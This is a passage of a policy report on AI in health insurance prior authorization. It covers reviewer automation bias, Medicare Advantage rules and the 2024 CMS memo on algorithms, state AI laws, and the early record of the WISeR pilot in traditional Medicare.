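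Human review depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree with the software. In *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to evaluate an AI recommendation properly, according to a summary from Stanford Health Policy.

Experiments on doctors elsewhere in medicine support this concern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists,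 the share fell from 82% to 46%.

These radiologists could see the patient's image and, unlike an insurer's doctors, had no employer that would save money if they agreed with the software. So access to the record and expertise probably aren't enough to stop reviewers from following mistaken software, though the results suggest that the AMA is right to ask for specialists. The size of the effect may be different in insurance, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong unusually often. But an insurer's reviewers could plausibly be swayed in the same way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which a language model's mistaken advice on diagnosis also swayed physicians.

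As a safeguard, the reviewer could read the record and reach a view before seeing the software's recommendation. The AMA's payer policy does not include this step. An insurer could also mix in test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and measure how often its reviewers catch them.

Human reviewers make mistakes without AI too. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was how his doctor had found the deficiency. An independent physician overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor appears to have considered the records and still reached a bad decision, which suggests that a reviewer's independence can matter as much as what the reviewer reads.

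Mello and her colleagues say that older algorithms and human reviewers both make frequent errors, and that insurers have not published the data needed to tell whether AI does better or worse. Without that data, neither the AMA nor insurers can show that their preferred approach, human review or AI tools, reduces wrongful denials overall. The researchers also see benefits in fully automating approvals with AI. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, so automation would leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. The AMA's policy would allow this because it requires a physician only when a system recommends limiting or denying care. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers call on insurers to vet and monitor their tools more closely, much as the AMA's audits would require.

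### What a real review would cost

If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 PxDx denials, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, enough to occupy about 70 doctors full time for the two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and add administrative expense to medicine.

For cheap tests, this cost may be the most effective part of the AMA's remedy. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, and that before PxDx, Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna estimated that denying the nerve test would save only about $135 per claim. If a doctor had to read each file, most of those denials would not be worth issuing, even if the doctor always agreed with the software. But Cigna would also pay for some tests that patients did not need, and its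 customers would bear part of that cost.

The cost of a physician's review would not deter insurers from denying long stays in nursing facilities. A few extra weeks can cost many thousands of dollars, so an insurer can pay for the review and still save money by denying coverage. UnitedHealth says it already has physicians make these decisions. The AMA's remedy would help these patients, who have the most to lose, only if the physicians exercised independent judgment.

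## What Medicare's rules allow and forbid

Every Medicare Advantage plan has to follow Medicare's rules, unlike the AMA's policy, which isn't binding on insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened those rules in April 2023 with a final rule, CMS-4201-F. It has applied to coverage since January 1, 2024.

### What a plan must do before it denies care

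In explaining the rule, CMS (2023) accepted that prior authorization helps plans contain costs and spares patients unnecessary care, but the rule limits the grounds on which plans can refuse coverage. Under § 422.101(b) of the Medicare regulations, plans must apply the coverage criteria of traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. These criteria come from statutes, regulations, and national and local coverage determinations, which are written decisions about when Medicare pays for a particular service.

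A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. Section 422.101(b)(6) requires the plan to publish those criteria and base them on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. If the criteria interpret or supplement a general Medicare provision, the plan must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care.

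Section 422.101(c) requires a plan to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when it judges medical necessity. If the plan expects to deny care as not medically necessary, § 422.566(d) requires a physician or another appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field to review the decision first. These rules would make batch denials like those ProPublica described at Cigna hard to defend in Medicare Advantage, because doctors cannot consider a patient's clinical notes without opening the file.

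### What the 2024 memo adds about algorithms

After the rule came out, CMS received questions about whether plans could still use algorithms. It answered on February 6, 2024, in a memo to all Medicare Advantage plans titled *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. The law firm Manatt's commentary, *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the lawsuits against Medicare Advantage plans prompted the memo.

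CMS wrote that plans may use software to assist with a coverage decision but are responsible for making sure the decision follows the rules. An algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, physician's recommendations or clinical notes. The words "instead of" allow a plan to consider a forecast alongside the patient's records, which the AMA's policy, taken literally, forbids.

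The memo applies this principle to the kind of decision at issue in the nH Predict lawsuits. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending coverage. The plan may end coverage only if the patient no longer meets the requirements for that level of care when the services end, and it must reassess the patient's condition to determine this before it sends the termination notice.

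Suppose a program predicts a stay of 20 days. If the patient still needs skilled nursing care on day 20, the plan must keep paying. It may stop paying that day if a reassessment shows that the patient no longer needs the care. Coverage that ends on the predicted day is therefore not in itself a violation, and an investigator would need the record of the reassessment to tell whether the plan followed the rules.

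The memo does not restrict how a plan uses the forecast to schedule reviews, so a coordinator could still set a review for around the predicted end of the stay.

CMS also bars plans from using AI to change their published criteria over time and from using predictive tools to apply internal criteria they have not made public. In principle, this prevents a plan from treating the predicted length of stay as an unwritten limit.

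The 2023 rule does not apply to Gene Lokken, whose coverage ended in July 2022. His family's remaining claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's contract, so the outcome of their case would not show whether the company complied with the rule. The memo is easier to change than the rule because it only interprets the regulations, so CMS could withdraw it without writing a new rule.

### How the rules compare with the AMA's demands

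Medicare's rules meet the AMA's basic demand that a qualified person consider the individual patient before a denial. But the reviewer does not have to be a physician, hold a license in the patient's state, or belong to the specialty that usually treats the condition. The rule and memo do not require a plan to offer to talk with the treating physician before denying care. They also do not require the plan to tell patients that it used software, disclose the data used to train the software, or publish approval and denial figures for each tool.

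Medicare's rules are stricter than the AMA's policy in other ways. The AMA's referral rule applies only when an automated system recommends limiting or denying care, while Medicare requires a clinician to review every denial based on medical necessity, whether or not software was involved. Section 422.626 also puts the burden of proof on the plan when a patient uses the fast appeal to contest the end of nursing or home health care. This helps patients who cannot find out how the plan reached its decision, but only if they appeal.

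### Audits and later federal rules

CMS planned to check compliance in 2024 by auditing plans that serve about 88% of people in Medicare Advantage. Physicians working for CMS would review some of the denied requests, and auditors would check that plans had made their internal criteria public and that suitably qualified clinicians had issued the denials. For violations, CMS can demand a corrective plan, impose fines or stop a plan from enrolling new members.

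These audits could catch denials that contradict the patient's records. They would be less likely to catch a reviewer who approves the software's recommendations without thinking, because many of those recommendations will be correct. The memo's audit plan does not include testing the software or measuring how often reviewers disagree with it.

CMS also has a form on which plans must list each internal criterion separately, identify the part of § 422.101(b)(6) that permits it, and quote any Medicare rule it supplements. The form could expose an improper written criterion, but it would not show a length-of-stay forecast that influences staff.

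In late 2024, CMS proposed rules on bias and discrimination in 2026 plans' use of AI, which would have given regulators specific requirements to enforce. The Trump administration did not finalize the rules, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Plans must still obey the Affordable Care Act's general ban on discrimination, and CMS had already told them in the memo to check their tools for bias before using them.

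Under federal deadlines that took effect on January 1, 2026, plans must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (Undark, 2026). Faster answers help patients, but the deadlines also give plans a reason to automate more of the work.

### Commercial insurance and the states

CMS's Medicare Advantage rules do not apply to the employer coverage that most working-age Americans have, a gap Ehrenfeld has pointed out. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. The Department of Labor oversees these self-funded plans under a federal law called ERISA, which requires a "full and fair" review of claims. KFF notes that the department has not yet explained what this requirement means for AI, but it did bring a case against a large plan administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without judging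 whether each one was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund for affected patients.

States regulate the insurance policies that people and employers buy. California's SB 1120 was the first state law on AI in coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage*. The law covers reviews before, during and after care. Under its main requirements, as described in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a tool must base medical necessity decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances, treat patients fairly, be open to inspection by state agencies and undergo periodic review.

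By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF's count. KFF gives examples of what they require:

| State | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Alabama | Prior authorization decisions made with AI must reflect the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
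| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to regulators, network providers, members and the public |
| California | Insurers must periodically assess and revise their tools to make them as accurate as possible |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect automated review systems at any time |
| Washington | Insurers must apply AI tools fairly and without discrimination |

Utah's disclosure rule and Texas's inspection power come closer to meeting the AMA's demands than anything in the CMS memo. But almost all of these laws apply to decisions about medical necessity, so they may not cover a program that rejects a claim because the plan excludes the service.

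They also do not protect most people with employer coverage, because ERISA generally exempts self-funded plans from state insurance law. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number of people in exempt plans at 156 million. That is probably too high, because it appears to count everyone with employer coverage, including people whose employers buy policies that states can regulate.

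The federal government may limit these laws further. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that restricts state regulation of AI and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. His administration later asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection laws in place. The order does not cancel the insurance laws. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot preempt state law, though the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states. Congress could override the insurance laws, but it is unclear whether lawmakers would treat rules on insurers' AI as AI regulation or as traditional insurance regulation.

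### WISeR: AI-supported review in traditional Medicare

While CMS was limiting how private plans use prior authorization, it was preparing to expand it in traditional Medicare. In 2023, services that required prior authorization made up less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers outpatient and physician services, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A different technology company handles the reviews in each state. The services under review include steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and arthroscopy for arthritic knees.

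GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, explains the procedure. A provider can request approval before treatment from the company or through Medicare's regional contractor. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay the claim. If it refuses and the provider provides the treatment anyway, the contractor denies the claim, and the denial can be appealed. A provider can also treat the patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the records before Medicare pays.

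CMS chose these services because it considers them prone to fraud, waste or overuse. KFF Health News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, which led federal inspectors to warn of fraud. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the purpose was to stop treatment that "some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you," not to deny care. At the same time, the administration was pressing private insurers to cut back on prior authorization. A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that both efforts protect patients and Medicare's money.

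CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, as the AMA demands, but the reviewer's employer can earn more when Medicare pays for less. These companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the program. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) notes that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce its pay. But EFF found in the records that low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. At the maximum rate, a company could earn $200 for preventing a $1,000 procedure, and would still earn at least $180 with poor scores.

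### What happened in the first months

Between January and March 2026, CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies. Genzeon was supposed to decide cases within three days, but in New Jersey it had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. CMS questioned Virtix Health's pattern of denials in Washington, and Innovaccer missed an extended deadline to open its online portal in Ohio. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the warnings do not show whether any patient lost necessary care.

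The evidence of delay is better. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The state's hospital association, which has an interest in opposing extra paperwork, supplied these figures to Senator Maria Cantwell, a critic of the program. But CMS's own letters confirm serious backlogs elsewhere, so the hospitals' account is plausible. *Physicians, Lawsuit Challenge Medicare’s WISeR Prior Auth Experiment* (2026) quotes Matthew Crooks, a pain specialist in Phoenix, who said that nearly three months in, Medicare had refused to pay for any epidural steroid injections, even those with valid authorization numbers. Arizona's new law on AI denials does not apply to Medicare.

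According to EFF, two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Medicare Advantage plans have approved more than 90% of requests in recent years, so Virtix's record looks extreme. But CMS chose the services WISeR covers because it suspected waste, and some early denials may have been for missing paperwork.

Some doctors blame AI for particular errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck, and the denial discussed the middle of the back. The head of Humata Health, the company responsible for Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any cases of its AI inventing information. A careless person could also have made either mistake. If these accounts are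 accurate, though, the human review that CMS requires missed errors that anyone who read the records should have noticed.

The best data so far are on how much care patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services combined.

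The approval requirement probably caused most of this drop. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include but never added. The data also included patients outside traditional Medicare, whom the program did not affect directly, so the drop among those it covered may have been larger.

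Still, the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all, and the researchers do not know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop was smaller in the second three months. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or some patients may have received treatment in spring that backlogs had delayed in winter.

### The AMA's position and the program's future

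The AMA wrote to CMS about WISeR in July 2025 and, according to Senior65, a website about Medicare coverage, urged it to pause the January start. By December, the association said its talks with the administration "seem to be making progress," as Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) reported. Other medical organizations, in a statement published by the neurosurgeons' association, AANS (2025), asked CMS to stop paying the companies a share of savings and instead use fixed fees or another arrangement that does not reward denials. This would remove a conflict of interest that human review leaves in place and fit the AMA's own 2023 condition that reviewers have no incentive to deny care.

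In April 2026, CMS delayed two of the services planned for WISeR, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. CMS maintains that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. But GAO concluded in May that the new procedure could affect which claims Medicare pays, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

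That decision made a repeal vote possible, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the measure. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that leaves the program running. The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to stop WISeR through the next spending bill.
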